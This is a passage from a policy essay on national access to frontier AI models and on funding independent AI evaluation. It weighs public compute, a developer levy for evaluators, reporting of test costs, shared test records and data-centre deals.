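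In his earlier post, Leicht argued that a country can't protect itself by stockpiling, because there are no strategic reserves of intelligence. That is true of tokens from a closed model, but a government can store an open-weight model and buy chips to run it. On most measures, that model would be several months behind the frontier, but no foreign government could switch it off. This would protect schools and tax offices fairly well, but it would do less for a cybersecurity agency facing an attacker with the latest model. The chips would also still have to come from abroad.

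Leicht doesn't think middle-sized countries can build their own frontier systems today. He wants them to keep some ability to build, as insurance, and to secure their data centres so that American companies can run models there without a high risk of theft.

### Who would pay for a remedy

The proposed remedies solve different problems, and several of them would leave the users of the best systems as hard to check as before.

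| Remedy | Who pays | What it would improve | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public compute | Taxpayers | Access for universities, public bodies and small firms | Closed models, unless developers license them |
| Funded access for evaluators | Developers, governments or donors | Independent testing at realistic budgets | Secret use by states and private buyers |
| Reporting what tests cost | Testers, at little expense | Understanding of test results | The cost of the tests |
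| Shared test results | Testers and their funders | Wasteful repetition | Tests of models nobody outside can use |
| Data-centre deals | The host country, through cheap energy | National access to frontier models | Oversight of how anyone uses them |

The American government set a precedent for public compute in the 1980s, when it funded university supercomputer centres. Those supercomputers were useful to anyone who could program them. A public data centre full of AI chips can run open-weight models immediately, but it can run Fable or Astra only if Anthropic or OpenAI agrees. A cheaper first step might be to buy tokens for researchers and award them on merit, as the National Center for Atmospheric Research did with hours on its Cray-1. Leicht is sceptical of more ambitious state involvement in AI development, which he thinks has a poor record.

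Evaluation costs far less than general access. With $10 million a year, an independent body could repeat the $320,000 leaderboard exercise 31 times, or run fewer tests with much larger budgets. Finding a suitable payer is harder than finding the money. Evaluators who depend on a developer's tokens may hesitate to criticise it, and evaluators who depend on a government are badly placed to investigate it. A levy on developers, paid into a fund that neither they nor ministers control, would reduce both problems. A levy of 0.1% of computing costs would have raised nearly $10 million from Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

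Better reporting is the cheapest of these measures. AISI wants testers to publish the limits they set on tokens, steps, time and money, so that readers can tell whether a low score reflects a weak model or tight limits. Gundlach and colleagues ask for price and resource data so that readers can tell whether a record score came from a better model or higher spending. Neither proposal would reveal how much a ministry or a developer spends on its own secret tasks. A law could require developers to report very large inference jobs, including their own, to an independent inspector, but the inspector would then hold sensitive information about many lawful users.

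Testers also pay repeatedly for the same information. A developer, a university, an auditor and a journalist may each run the same model on the same benchmark and publish little more than the final score. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* recommends sharing the full records of these runs in a common format, so that the next group can spend its money on new questions. Sharing would help most with models that are generally available to buy.

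Data-centre deals would serve national access better than oversight. Leicht argues that they would also give American technology firms a reason to lobby against any order from Washington to withdraw access, since the firms would have money invested in the host country. That lobbying might fail in a security crisis, when the host would need the models most. The host would also pay for the energy from the first day, while the value of its promised access to frontier models would depend on how scarce such access later became.
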